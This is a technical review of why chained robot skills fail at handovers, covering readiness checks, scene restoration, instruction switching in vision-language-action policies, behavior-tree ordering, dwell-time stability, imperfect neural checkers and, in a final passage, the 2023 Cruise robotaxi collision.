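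In the third group, which skill is at fault depends on what navigation is required to do, as it did when the kitchen robot stopped too far from its mug. Navigation may only have to get the robot to the right part of the room, or it may have to get the robot within arm's reach of the target.

Rui and colleagues compared these two contracts by running the same ten tasks with each version of the navigation check and changing nothing else.

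| | Robot reached the area | Target within arm's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation attempts | 74 | 99 |
| Failures of readiness for the next skill | 23 | 35 |
| Wrong or unseen targets | 31 | 37 |
| Fumbled actions | 61 | 58 |
| Tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The stricter check found 12 more readiness failures and led to 25 more navigation attempts. The completed task was turning on the radio. At the first check, the verifier found no radio close up in the head camera's view, so the agent sent the robot to navigate again. The robot later reached the radio and switched it on. This is weak evidence of an improvement, since each version had only one run per task and the robot's progress on the radio task varied widely between runs.

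The number of fumbled actions hardly changed, which suggests that starting too soon was not the main problem. Rui and colleagues found that at most handovers, the policy ran out of steps before reaching a state from which the next skill could start. A stricter check can stop the agent from moving on too early, but it cannot make the navigation skill better at reaching such a state.

### A readiness test for each next skill

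In that experiment, the arm's-reach requirement was a sentence added to the navigation skill's own condition. Rui and colleagues propose a more general rule in which the agent moves on only when

φ ∧ ρ

holds. Here φ is the condition that the current skill should achieve, and ρ is a readiness condition that depends on the next skill. Before picking up an object, ρ would require the object to be in view and within reach of the gripper. Before opening a door, the robot would need to see and reach the handle. Before placing something in a container, it would need to be holding the object, with the container within reach and its opening accessible.

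This rule makes the contract explicit and attaches it to the skill that needs it, so navigation can stop at different distances for different purposes. Nine skills need only nine readiness conditions, whereas separate rules for every ordered pair would number 81. Nobody has tested the rule yet, because it requires a verifier that knows which skill comes next, and its value will depend on how accurate that verifier is.

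The accuracy of the current verifier is only partly known. Two of the researchers audited a sample of its decisions without seeing its answers. They agreed with each other on 21 of the cases it had rejected, and confirmed the rejection in 20 of them. They report no such figure for wrong acceptances, which matter just as much at a handover. When the task was to bring in wood, the system recorded 15 of 16 skill attempts as successes, but the person who scored the videos credited at most two of the thirteen planned steps in any run. The scoring gave no credit for valid alternative plans, which could explain some of the difference. The verifier may also have accepted steps that the robot had not completed.

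### How much the handovers are to blame

The argument that handovers cause failures relies on the high snapshot scores, which come from small samples and use a different measure of success from the chained runs. A vision-language model, with human review, judged the skills when they were tested alone. One person scored the chained runs from video, and the simulator's own rules determined whether a task was complete.

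Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Skill*, tested single skills in the same benchmark with a stricter measure. They also started each skill from a restored state, but the simulator checked whether the skill had achieved its goal. On average, a policy based on π0.5 completed 48.4% of the skills in a task, and one based on another model, GR00T, completed 42.5%. Picking up objects was among the weakest skills, although it had succeeded in 28 of 29 attempts in Rui and colleagues' tests.

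The choice between these figures changes the diagnosis. If each step succeeds 48.4% of the time and a run ends at its first failure, the robot would complete about 9% of the average plan in the ten chained tasks. The observed 19.5% is higher, so weak skills alone could account for the result. But Ma and colleagues trained a single policy for 34 types of skill across 50 tasks, whereas Rui and colleagues trained specialized checkpoints, which may really be better.

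An average over a category of skills can also hide large differences between tasks. One policy that Ma and colleagues tested opened doors in 9% of attempts while making popcorn and in 78% while cooking hot dogs. The best way to test whether a skill fails because of the state the previous skill left would be oracle substitution, in which the simulator puts the robot and objects into a good starting state before each skill. Rui and colleagues could not do this because their live system could not restore such states.

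### When an irrelevant change stops the next skill

A readiness test like the one Rui and colleagues propose checks whether the next skill is physically possible. A skill can pass that test and still fail because the scene looks different from those it was trained on. Yang and colleagues call this observation-space shift. In their example, one skill puts a potato in a bowl and the next moves the bowl to a cabinet. The robot can still move the bowl with the potato in it, but the second skill was trained only with an empty bowl.

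A fact about the scene is irrelevant to a skill if it appears in neither the skill's preconditions nor its effects. Observation-space shift occurs when an earlier skill changes a fact that is irrelevant to the next skill, the change shows up in the camera images, and the next skill performs worse as a result.

Yang and colleagues made one irrelevant change to each of 44 single-skill tasks in LIBERO, a simulator for robot manipulation. They tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, and three policies that imitate demonstrations. The change reduced success in 50% to 68% of the tasks, depending on the policy. In the affected tasks, the average relative drop in success ranged from 34% to 67%. Two or three changes reduced success more than one did.

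More varied training data did not reliably help when Yang and colleagues tested it. They generated 1,727 altered versions of the tasks and replayed the original demonstrations in them, producing 57,000 demonstrations, nearly 30 times as many as before. Success on the altered tasks rose from 25% to 31% for the weakest policy and stayed at 54% for OpenVLA. For the other two policies it fell, from 67% to 54% and from 74% to 64%. The replayed demonstrations changed how the scene looked but not how the robot moved, so these results don't rule out that richer kinds of data would help.

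The selector called the right skill in a state where the task was possible, so this is not a selection error. As with the stuck door, the failure is an execution error or a coverage gap, depending on whether the skill is supposed to handle a full bowl. Demonstrations show where a skill has worked but not where it is supposed to work, so they don't settle the question.

### Putting the scene back

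*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did the kind of oracle substitution that the BEHAVIOR-1K study lacked. It used chains of three skills built from the *BOSS* tasks and focused on ten that usually failed. The skills in these ten chains succeeded 79% of the time on average when run alone. When they were run in sequence, the robot completed the first skill in 88.5% of runs, the first two in 34.3% and all three in 7.6%.

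When a skill stalled, the simulator could return the whole scene to the state in which the skill had learned to work. With this perfect reset, the robot completed 51.8% of the chains. Three independent skills that each succeed 79% of the time would complete about 49%, so the reset removed nearly all the failures beyond those expected from the skills' own failure rates. For these chains, the main problem was the states left behind by earlier skills.

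Wagh and colleagues also reset parts of the scene separately. In this smaller experiment, the robot completed 9.8% of the chains without a reset and 13.2% when only its arm returned to its starting position. The completion rate rose to 21.2% when the arm and the drawers were reset, and to 26.8% when the arm and the objects that the next skill did not use were reset. The object that the next skill had to handle was typically only a centimeter out of place. Most of the drop in performance came from things the next skill did not need to touch, such as a drawer that an earlier skill had left open.

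A real robot cannot instantly reset its kitchen, so it uses a restoration skill, a policy trained only to put the scene back. A small network estimates from the camera images how far the current skill has progressed. If the estimate stops rising, the restoration skill closes the open drawer, the arm returns to its starting position, and the robot tries the original skill again. The skills were also trained further on the imperfect states that restoration leaves behind.

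| Response to the stalled skill | Chains completed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Return the arm and retry | 12.9% |
| Extra training only | 11.4% |
| Restoration only | 17.5% |
| Restoration and extra training | 26.5% |
| Perfect reset by the simulator | 51.8% |

Retrying helped little because the cause of the failure remained. In one test, the original policy failed all eight attempts from the handover state, though it succeeded in at least one of eight from a clean start.

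Restoration gives the selector another skill that it can choose wrongly. It helped when an open drawer got in the way of a skill that did not use the drawer. In one such chain, retrying never worked and restoration succeeded 27% of the time. Restoration hurt when the next skill was a drawer operation. In another chain, restoration without the extra training reduced success from 32% to 21% because it undid the skill's work. Calling restoration there is a selection error, since retrying gave 30%. If a loose object was the obstacle, the drawer skill could not help, which is a coverage gap.

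Putting the scene back can also undo changes the person wanted, so a restoration skill has to distinguish intended changes from accidental ones. Yang and colleagues had already objected that taking the potato out of the bowl would undo the previous step. The chains that Wagh and colleagues used move on as soon as a skill meets its goal, so closing a drawer that the first skill was meant to open need not count as a failure, even though the person who asked for it to be opened might want it left open.

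The evidence from a real arm is much weaker. Restoration rescued 3 of 21 failed attempts to place an object, compared with 0 of 19 without it. The progress monitor's performance could be explained by chance, partly because a camera outside the robot often doesn't show that a grasp has failed.

### Training from the predecessor's end states

Nouri and colleagues instead widened the next skill's range of starting states before any chain of skills had failed. A simulated arm had to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. They trained the reaching skill until it was reliable, ran it 500 times, and saved the complete simulator state each time it succeeded. They then trained the grasping skill from random samples of these states, and used the states where grasping succeeded as the starting states for lifting.

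The full chain succeeded in 85.8% of 450 runs. Each skill's success rate in the chain was within 3 percentage points of its rate when run alone, so the handovers reduced success very little. Of the 64 failures, 20 occurred while reaching, 38 while grasping and 6 while lifting. Most failures were ordinary execution errors, and the engineer's next job would be to improve the grasp.

They then froze these skills and added a fourth, which placed the cube on another cube. It too learned from the states in which the previous skill ended. The robot stacked the cubes in 71.6% of runs, and the new placing skill accounted for 63 of the 128 failures. The older skills did not have to change, which is an advantage of training the later skill to start from more states rather than training the earlier one to end in fewer.

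Wagh and colleagues gave their skills extra training that followed a similar idea, but on its own it raised chain success only from 7.6% to 11.4%. Ten times as many demonstrations brought it to 11.7%. Several differences could explain the contrast with Nouri and colleagues' results. Nouri and colleagues gave their skills exact positions instead of camera images, so an open drawer or a second cube could not confuse a skill that had no information about it. Their skills also learned by trial and error and always ran in the same order, with the cube starting in nearly the same place.

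The method also needs a simulator that can save and reload any state. The task may not have needed separate skills. A single policy trained on the whole lifting task succeeded 91.4% of the time on average, although it took about 50% more training and one of its 15 training runs failed completely.

### When the running policy ignores a switch

In all these cases, one skill had stopped and the next could not work from the state it left. The opposite fault is that the robot carries on with the old task after the selector has correctly decided to switch. In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this fault in LIBERO with π0.5 and its predecessor π0. For these models, a switch is just a new written instruction to the same network.

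The main test used two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet. The robot began fetching one bowl, and then the instruction changed to fetching the other. The early switch came at step 2. Committed switches came between steps 12 and 42, mostly before the robot had touched anything. Late switches came at steps 52 and 62, after it had grasped the first bowl. The table shows how often the robot completed the new task, with and without two remedies.

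| Policy and remedy | Early | Committed | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, none | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0, return to the starting pose | 100% | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| π0, move into the new task | 97.5% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| π0.5, none | 97.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| π0.5, return to the starting pose | 97.5% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| π0.5, move into the new task | 95.0% | 93.1% | 86.2% |

Without a remedy, π0.5 finished the old task in 72% of the committed trials and got stuck in 27%. By step 10, the chance of a successful switch had fallen to half or less. The gripper would not close on the bowl for about another 30 to 40 steps, so the robot could still easily have turned toward the other bowl.

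In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with a different simulated arm. When the instruction changed during a task, three policies carried out the new one in 18.3% to 35.5% of trials on average. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 6 of 20 trials when the new instruction required the same skill on another object, and in 1 of 20 when it required a different skill. But when the instruction changed from placing an object to pushing it, the simulated policies succeeded in 85% to 91% of trials.

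### Why the new instruction has no effect

Li, Liu and colleagues trace the fault to the training data. Let χ be everything the policy can observe about the robot and the scene, including the robot's recent motion, and let l be the instruction. In ordinary demonstrations, the instruction stays the same throughout. Once the arm is heading for one of the bowls, its motion reveals the task, so the instruction is a function of χ, l = g(χ).

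On every training example l equals g(χ), so a policy that uses l in these states and one that ignores it and uses g(χ) instead produce the same actions and have the same training error. Training therefore does not favor the policy that uses the instruction, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not change this. The policies differ only when l ≠ g(χ), which happens when somebody changes the instruction partway through.

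The researchers also measured how much effect the new instruction had. Let d be the change in planned motion that the new task requires, and Δ the change that the policy makes when it receives the new instruction. They define the transmission ratio as

ρ = ⟨Δ, d⟩ / ‖d‖²

which is 1 if the policy makes the full change in the right direction and 0 if it makes none. (This ρ is unrelated to the readiness condition above.) For π0.5, the ratio fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.42 at step 10 and 0.01 at step 20. Over the same period, the network's attention to the words of the instruction barely declined. By step 10, a simple classifier could identify the task from the policy's image features alone with 100% accuracy.

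Another test supports this explanation. When the new instruction kept the same bowl but changed its destination, the robot followed every switch up to step 40. At that point its motion showed which bowl it was fetching but not where it would put the bowl, so the policy still needed the instruction.

### Making the robot switch

If the robot's position determines what the policy does, moving the robot should work better than repeating the instruction. Both remedies in the table move the robot. One returns the arm to its starting pose and then gives the new instruction. The other moves the arm to a position from shortly before the grasp in earlier successful runs of the new task, and lets the unchanged policy continue from there. Methods meant to strengthen the instruction's effect without moving the robot succeeded in at most 11.2% of committed switches.

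The more elaborate remedy can be less reliable than returning to the start. In a varied set of kitchen tasks, with switches at step 20, it worked in 70.8% of trials for π0.5, while returning to the start worked in 97.9%. It also needs a store of successful runs in the same workspace. Its main advantage is that the arm's motion changes much less abruptly at the switch.

Training can also reduce the fault. Li, Liu and colleagues produced about 600 simulated episodes, most of which included a switch, and trained π0.5 on them by ordinary imitation. The model then followed 87.5% of committed switches without any other remedy, compared with 1.2% before. This fits their explanation, because the new data included states in which the motion no longer revealed the instruction. With the same training, π0 reached only 62.5%.

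An earlier remedy, *SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), used existing demonstrations to create training examples of switching, which avoided collecting new switching data. It trained a policy to choose between three modes: continue, reverse its recent actions, or move to the starting pose of the new task. If the instruction changes while the robot is touching an object, the policy should reverse so that the robot puts the object back. If the robot is touching nothing, it should go straight to the new starting pose.

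In LIBERO, SwitchVLA succeeded in 93.5% of switches before contact, 50.9% during contact and 68.7% after the first task had ended. For π0, the figures were 40.7%, 8.3% and 10.2%. On two real robot workstations, SwitchVLA followed about 95% of switches during contact and π0 followed none. The later study divided its phases differently. Its early switches and most of its committed switches came before contact. This may be why π0 did moderately well before contact in these tests but failed all the committed switches in the later study.

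The selector chose the correct skill in these experiments, and that skill usually worked when the robot began it from a suitable position. The failure was in interrupting the previous skill. In the options framework, the selector can end a skill, and the next policy takes control. When a single network runs every skill, the selector can only send it a new sentence, and standard training does not ensure that the sentence has any effect. Having the selector first return the arm to its starting pose solved most of the problem without changing the policy.

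The contract also has to cover what the robot is holding. In the bowl experiments, both remedies made the robot open its gripper and drop the first bowl, but the trial still counted as a success if the robot then delivered the second. In SwitchVLA's tests, a dropped object counted as a failure. The stricter rule is right for a kitchen robot because the object could be a full mug.

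## A pick-and-place behavior tree that switches back and forth

Even when every handover is possible, a robot can fail if its selector keeps switching between two skills that undo each other's progress. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to fetch a cube and place it at a delivery point. The robot drives to the delivery point without the cube, sets off to fetch it, and turns back as soon as it leaves the delivery point. This happens because its selector, a behavior tree, has two checks in the wrong order.

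### How a behavior tree chooses

The top node of a behavior tree, its root, sends out a signal called a tick at regular intervals, often many times a second. The tick passes down through the branches, and a skill runs only while ticks reach it. In the standard definitions, which Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) set out in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, every node that receives a tick returns Success, Failure or Running. Four kinds of node do most of the work:

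- An Action runs a skill. It returns Running until the skill has achieved its goal or failed.
- A Condition checks a fact, such as whether the gripper holds a cube, and immediately returns Success or Failure.
- A Sequence ticks the nodes below it from left to right. It stops at the first one that returns Failure or Running and returns the same value. It returns Success only if all of them succeed.
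- A Fallback also ticks from left to right, but it stops at the first node that returns Success or Running. It returns Failure only if all of them fail.

A common pattern is a Fallback with a Condition on the left and an Action on the right that makes the Condition true. With "cube in hand?" on the left and "pick up cube" on the right, the robot picks up the cube only if it isn't already holding it.

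Because every tick starts from the root, the tree rechecks earlier conditions while a later skill is running. Colledanchise and Ögren give the example of a robot carrying a ball to a bin when someone takes the ball and puts it on the floor. At the next tick, the check for whether the ball is close returns Failure, so ticks stop reaching the action that drives to the bin, and the robot goes back for the ball. Under call-and-return, it would have kept driving to the bin without the ball.

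### The robot that turns back

Iovino and colleagues' tree comes from a planner that works backward from the goal. To place the cube, the robot must be at the delivery point and must have the cube in its hand. The planner turns each requirement into a Fallback that checks it and, if necessary, makes it true. The result is a Sequence with three parts:

1. Robot at delivery? If not, move to delivery.
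2. Cube in hand? If not, move to the cube and pick it up.
3. Place the cube.

Suppose the tree ticks ten times a second and the robot starts ten seconds' drive from the delivery point.

| Tick | Position of the robot | Robot at delivery? | Cube in hand? | Action that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | On the way to delivery | Failure | Not checked | Move to delivery |
| 101 | At delivery | Success | Failure | Move to cube |
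| 102 | Just outside delivery | Failure | Not checked | Move to delivery |
| 103 | At delivery | Success | Failure | Move to cube |

The last two rows then repeat until something outside the tree stops the robot, such as a limit on the number of ticks. Both driving actions work, and either would reach its destination if the tree let it finish. This is a selection error, and a clear one, because the same actions complete the task if the planner swaps the first two parts:

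1. Cube in hand? If not, move to the cube and pick it up.
2. Robot at delivery? If not, move to delivery.
3. Place the cube.

The robot now fetches the cube first. While it drives to the delivery point, the check "cube in hand?" keeps returning Success, so the tree doesn't send the robot back. Iovino and colleagues' planner avoids the fault by comparing the order of the checks with the order in which the plan carries out the actions.

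### Why one order works

*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) proves a general result that explains the difference. The result requires each action in a Sequence to keep every condition to its left true. The repaired tree meets this requirement because driving to the delivery point keeps the cube in the hand. In the original tree, the robot would have to stay at the delivery point while fetching the cube, which is possible only if the cube is within reach.

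If the actions meet this requirement and each runs for at most τ seconds before the next takes over, a tree with N actions reaches its goal within Nτ seconds. The cube task has four actions, so with a 30-second limit on each, it takes at most two minutes.

Ögren and Sprague also cite a bound that allows for the setbacks real robots have, such as a cube slipping out of the gripper. With N actions, if each change of action goes forward with probability at least p, the expected number of changes before the goal is at most N/pᴺ. For four actions and p = 0.9, the bound is 6.1. In the faulty tree, the change from "move to cube" to "pick up cube" never happens, so p is zero and the bound is infinite.

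Some loops are harmless. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (Sprague and Ögren, 2023) discusses a robot that surveys a long path and goes home to recharge whenever its battery falls below 20%. It repeatedly leaves the path and returns, but each trip covers more of the path. The paper's theorem allows such loops if there is an upper limit on how long the robot can stay in one. The designer has to establish that limit from knowledge of the task, which here means the length of the path and its distance from the charger.

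### Memory and minimum running times

Some behavior trees use nodes with memory, which record that a child has succeeded and do not tick it again until the whole Sequence has finished. With memory, the robot in the faulty tree would no longer turn back. It would drive to the delivery point, then drive to the cube and pick it up. But the tree would still have "robot at delivery" marked as done, so the robot would try to place the cube where it had found it.

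If the placing skill returns Failure without opening the gripper, the Sequence fails and its memory clears. On a second pass, the robot carries the cube to the delivery point and places it correctly. If the skill opens the gripper instead, the cube is back where it started.

Memory also has a drawback in the repaired tree. If the cube slips out on the way, the robot drives on to the delivery point without it. Colledanchise and Ögren consider trees that use only memory nodes to be of limited use because they can't react to such changes.

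Constant rechecking has limits. Calvert (2026), in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, describes a working system that does not tick from the root, partly because its operators edit the tree while the robot is running and need a marker for the current step. Calvert also points out that a robot halfway through a door can't simply switch to a new goal. It has to finish or run a special routine for backing out, and the right routine depends on its body position. Ticking from the root can detect that the goal has changed, but the tree still needs a safe way to leave the current skill.

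Another possible remedy is a minimum running time, which stops the tree from switching away from an action too soon. In the faulty tree, this only makes the loop longer. If the cube is eight seconds away and every action must run for at least five, the robot turns back after five seconds. If the minimum is eight seconds, the robot reaches the cube, but at the next tick it is not at the delivery point, so the tree sends it back before it can pick anything up. The minimum would have to cover both driving to the cube and grasping it.

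### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Minimum running times work better for a related fault in control theory. Switching between two controllers can drive a system away from its target even if both are stable, meaning that each alone would bring the system back from any small disturbance. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) develops tools for analyzing such cases.

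Suppose two controllers are each designed to bring a point (x, y) to the origin. Primes denote rates of change per second.

Controller A: x′ = −0.1x + 2y, y′ = −0.5x − 0.1y

Controller B: x′ = −0.1x + 0.5y, y′ = −2x − 0.1y

Either controller alone moves the point clockwise around the origin on an ellipse that shrinks by about 10% per second. A's ellipse is twice as wide as it is tall, and B's has the same shape rotated by 90 degrees.

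Suppose the selector runs A when x and y have the same sign and B when they have opposite signs. A point that starts at (0, 1) moves along A's wide ellipse to (1.71, 0) in 1.57 seconds. B then moves it along a tall ellipse to (0, −2.92). After one full turn around the origin, which takes 6.3 seconds, the point is 8.5 times as far from the origin as when it started. If the two controllers are swapped in this rule, the point reaches the origin faster than under either one alone. *A Simple Loop Dwell Time Approach for Stability of Switched Systems* (2017) notes that suitable switching can even stabilize a system whose controllers are all unstable.

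Branicky's main tool, multiple Lyapunov functions, gives each controller its own measure of distance from the target. A suitable measure for A is x² + 4y², which always falls while A is running. It falls from 4 to 2.9 during A's first turn, but B raises it to 34 before A runs again. Each controller lowers its own measure while it runs but raises the other's by more.

The usual remedy is a dwell time, a minimum length for every interval between switches. *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (2014) explains that switching between stable controllers is stable if each one runs for long enough. In this example, a controller can at most double the distance by moving the point from the short side of its ellipse to the long side. Meanwhile, the shrinking multiplies the distance by e^(−0.1t) after t seconds. An interval of t seconds therefore multiplies the distance by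 at most 2e^(−0.1t), which is less than 1 for intervals of at least seven seconds and 0.74 at ten seconds.

*A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits the idea to Morse and Hespanha. It also describes a looser version, average dwell time, which sets a minimum only for the average interval between switches, so an occasional quick switch does no harm.

A dwell time works here because both controllers have the same target, so running either one for longer brings the point closer to it. In the cube task, the two driving actions have different targets, so running one for longer takes the robot farther from the other action's target. An engineer who sees a robot switching back and forth therefore needs to know whether the skills conflict even when they run to completion, because slower switching won't help if they do.

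### When a Fallback helps

Adding a backup skill seems as if it should only make a robot more capable. Sprague and Ögren prove that this is true under certain conditions. Let B₁ be the set of states from which the preferred skill reaches its goal and B₂ the corresponding set for the backup. The Fallback then succeeds from every state in either set,

B₀ = B₁ ∪ B₂

if the following conditions hold:

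- Each skill reaches its goal within a limited time from every state in its set, without leaving the set on the way.
- The preferred skill returns Failure in every state outside B₁.
- Every state in which the backup returns Success lies inside B₁.

For example, the preferred skill might be grasping a mug, which works within 70 centimeters, and the backup might be driving closer. If the drive ends 50 centimeters from the mug, the robot can pick it up from anywhere it can drive from.

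The guarantee fails if the grasp returns Running at 90 centimeters while the arm stretches toward a mug it can't reach, because the Fallback then never ticks the drive. It also fails if the drive counts as finished a meter away. The grasp returns Failure there and the drive returns Success, so the Fallback returns Success while the mug is still on the table.

The proof treats each return value as a function of the current state. The state therefore has to include the number of attempts, or the tree could repeat a failed grasp forever. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a node that prevents this repetition by letting its child fail a set number of times and returning Failure from then on.

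### Adding an unreliable neural controller

A neural network may be faster than a hand-designed controller in most situations and fail unpredictably in others. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, show how a tree can use one safely. At each tick, their tree goes through three steps:

1. If the robot is too close to danger, run an emergency routine.
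2. Otherwise, if the time limit for the neural controller has passed, run a reliable model-based controller.
3. Otherwise, run the neural controller.

They prove that the robot stays out of danger and reaches its goal within a bounded time, however badly the neural network behaves. If the emergency routine needs at most 10 seconds, the model-based controller needs at most 60, and the neural controller is limited to 20, the robot finishes within 90 seconds. They illustrate the method with a cart that must swing up a pole and balance it.

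The proof makes demanding assumptions about everything except the network. The emergency routine must take over early enough that no other controller can reach the danger in a single time step. The model-based controller must have the same goal as the neural one and reach it from every state in which the emergency routine hands back control, without triggering that routine again. Otherwise, the two could alternate forever.

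That last requirement is hard to meet with a single threshold, so Sprague and Ögren also prove a version with two. A robot near a cliff might start its emergency routine one meter from the edge and stop it only at two meters. A thermostat uses the same method, called hysteresis, to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds. In their 2023 paper, they instead let the neural controller resume only after the risk has been acceptable for T seconds, which amounts to a dwell time for the risk-reducing routine.

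The guarantee also requires a backup that is known to work. Showing that a backup works is realistic for balancing a pole, but much harder for a robot in a kitchen or a car on a public road.

### When the check is a neural network too

Both proofs assume that a check correctly reports the state of the world. A clock or a good distance sensor can meet this assumption. But a camera-based check must infer the state from an image alone, and current systems often use another neural network to do this.

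*From Dialogue to Execution* (Suzuki, Hori and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for making smoothies. A language model writes the behavior tree, and a two-armed robot puts replica fruit into a blender, closes the lid and presses the switches. Each action has its own learned policy. After each attempt, a vision-language model compares images from before and after the action to judge whether it worked. If three attempts fail, the tree calls a member of staff.

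The table shows how often each action succeeded in ten trials. The right-hand column uses Suzuki and colleagues' formula for three independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the success rate of one attempt.

| Action | One attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Insert strawberry | 30% | 65.7% |
| Insert banana | 60% | 93.6% |
| Insert kiwi | 60% | 93.6% |
| Close lid | 70% | 97.3% |
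| Press switch on or off | 100% | 100% |

From these rates, they estimate that the robot would complete a smoothie with two strawberries 34% of the time and one with six strawberries 6% of the time. They conclude that the weakest skill limits the system more than planning does. This is plausible for the strawberries, but the formula assumes that the vision-language model makes no mistakes, and they did not measure its accuracy separately.

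Suzuki and colleagues instruct the model to return Failure when it is uncertain. They reason that a wrong Failure wastes at most the robot's remaining attempts, whereas after a wrong Success the tree moves on without the strawberry and the damage is "bounded by nothing". However, a wrong Failure can also do harm if the action is not safe to repeat. For example, a robot that has already put in the strawberry may add another, although the customer asked for a specific number.

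A wrong Success violates the conditions for both kinds of guarantee. In a Sequence, the next skill starts from a state it may not be able to handle. In a Fallback, the backup never runs because the preferred skill appears to have worked. Sprague and Ögren's tree can tolerate an unreliable skill because its checks are reliable, but it has no such protection against a check that is wrong. The household robots' verifier apparently made this kind of mistake when the task was to bring in wood.

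### Three tries with an imperfect checker

A hypothetical example shows how much a few wrong Successes matter. Suppose a skill works 80% of the time, and a checker accepts every success but also accepts 10% of failures. On each attempt there are three possible outcomes:

- The skill works and the tree moves on, with probability 0.80.
- The skill fails but the checker accepts it, with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. This is a false advance.
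- The skill fails and the checker rejects it, with probability 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. The robot tries again if it has attempts left.

The robot makes a second attempt with probability 0.18 and a third with probability 0.18² = 0.0324, so the expected number of attempts is 1.2124. Over three independent attempts, the chance of true success is 0.80 × 1.2124 = 97.0%, and the chance of a false advance is 0.02 × 1.2124 = 2.4%. The tree uses its fallback only if all three attempts fail visibly, which happens with probability 0.18³ = 0.6%, so false advances are four times as common as fallbacks.

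The table compares this result with other assumptions.

| Case | True success | False advance | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80.0% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| Three attempts | 97.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited attempts | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Three attempts, perfect checker | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Three attempts, skill works 30% of the time | 60.8% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| Three attempts, skill always works in 80% of scenes and never in the rest | 80.0% | 5.4% | 14.6% |

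Retries remove most of the visible failures but none of the false advances, because the checker may accept a failure on any retry. Attempts after the third add almost no benefit. A perfect checker would prevent about 2.2 of the 3.0 percentage points of failure, so at this stage the engineer should improve the checker before adding more attempts.

The four-to-one ratio depends on the skill. If the skill works only 30% of the time, like the strawberry skill, fallbacks outnumber false advances, although false advances are also far more common than before. The last row describes a skill that fails for a lasting reason, such as an open drawer in the way. Retrying never helps in those scenes, but it gives the checker three chances to make a mistake, so the rate of false advances more than doubles. The household robots' repeated failures from the same state suggest that this case may be closer to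 reality than the one where each attempt fails independently.

False advances also make the robot's records misleading. With three independent attempts, each step would be logged as a success 99.4% of the time. Over ten such steps, assuming that a missed step doesn't disrupt the later ones, 94% of tasks would appear to finish normally, but only 74% would have every step done correctly. Suzuki and colleagues argue that their tree makes failures easy to trace because each action has its own policy and node. That is true of failures the checker catches, but if it misses a strawberry that fell on the table, every node is recorded as Success.

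Both the skill and the selector are at fault in a false advance. The skill made an execution error, and the selector then moved on even though another attempt had an 80% chance of working. The selector would have chosen correctly if its information had been correct, so improving its rule for choosing would not help.

Checking again later would catch some of these mistakes. The smoothie tree could check for all the fruit again before closing the lid. A tree that ticks its conditions continuously rechecks them automatically, but wrong Failures then become a problem. Suppose a camera-based "cube in hand?" check is wrong once in a hundred ticks. During a one-minute drive at ten ticks a second, it would report a missing cube about six times, and each time the robot would start driving back to where it had found the cube.

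Requiring five Failures in a row would almost eliminate these false alarms if the errors were independent, and would delay the tree's reaction by half a second. But an arm that blocks the camera for three seconds produces thirty errors in a row. Ignoring those would require a delay of more than three seconds, and the same delay would apply when the cube had really fallen.

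## Two robotaxi incidents: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

A robotaxi, which carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, has to choose its next action based on an imperfect description of the scene, and a wrong choice can injure someone or block an ambulance. In October 2023, a San Francisco robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. In December 2025, during a blackout in the same city, robotaxis run by Waymo, a division of Alphabet, stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for remote staff, who had more requests than they could handle.

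The Cruise car moved without requesting human guidance, whereas the Waymo cars requested it and stayed where they were. Both cases involve a minimal risk condition, the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this condition is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops and what it does to get there.

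### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the collision by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. The table combines Exponent's timeline with Koopman's.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
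|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer away |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
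| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The second stop was partly luck. The pedestrian's legs made one rear wheel turn at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman notes that without that check, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

### Staying put or pulling over

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the driving software's Collision Detection Subsystem both detected collisions and chose the response, so it was the selector. It could choose an emergency stop, in which the car brakes and stays where it is, or an "outermost lane stop", in which the car drives to the edge of the road. Pulling over after a light scrape gets the car out of traffic and lowers the risk of a second crash, but any movement is dangerous when a person is under the car.

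The choice depended on three main inputs:

- **What the car hit.** The software separated motor vehicles and other large objects from vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. It put anything it couldn't identify in the second group.
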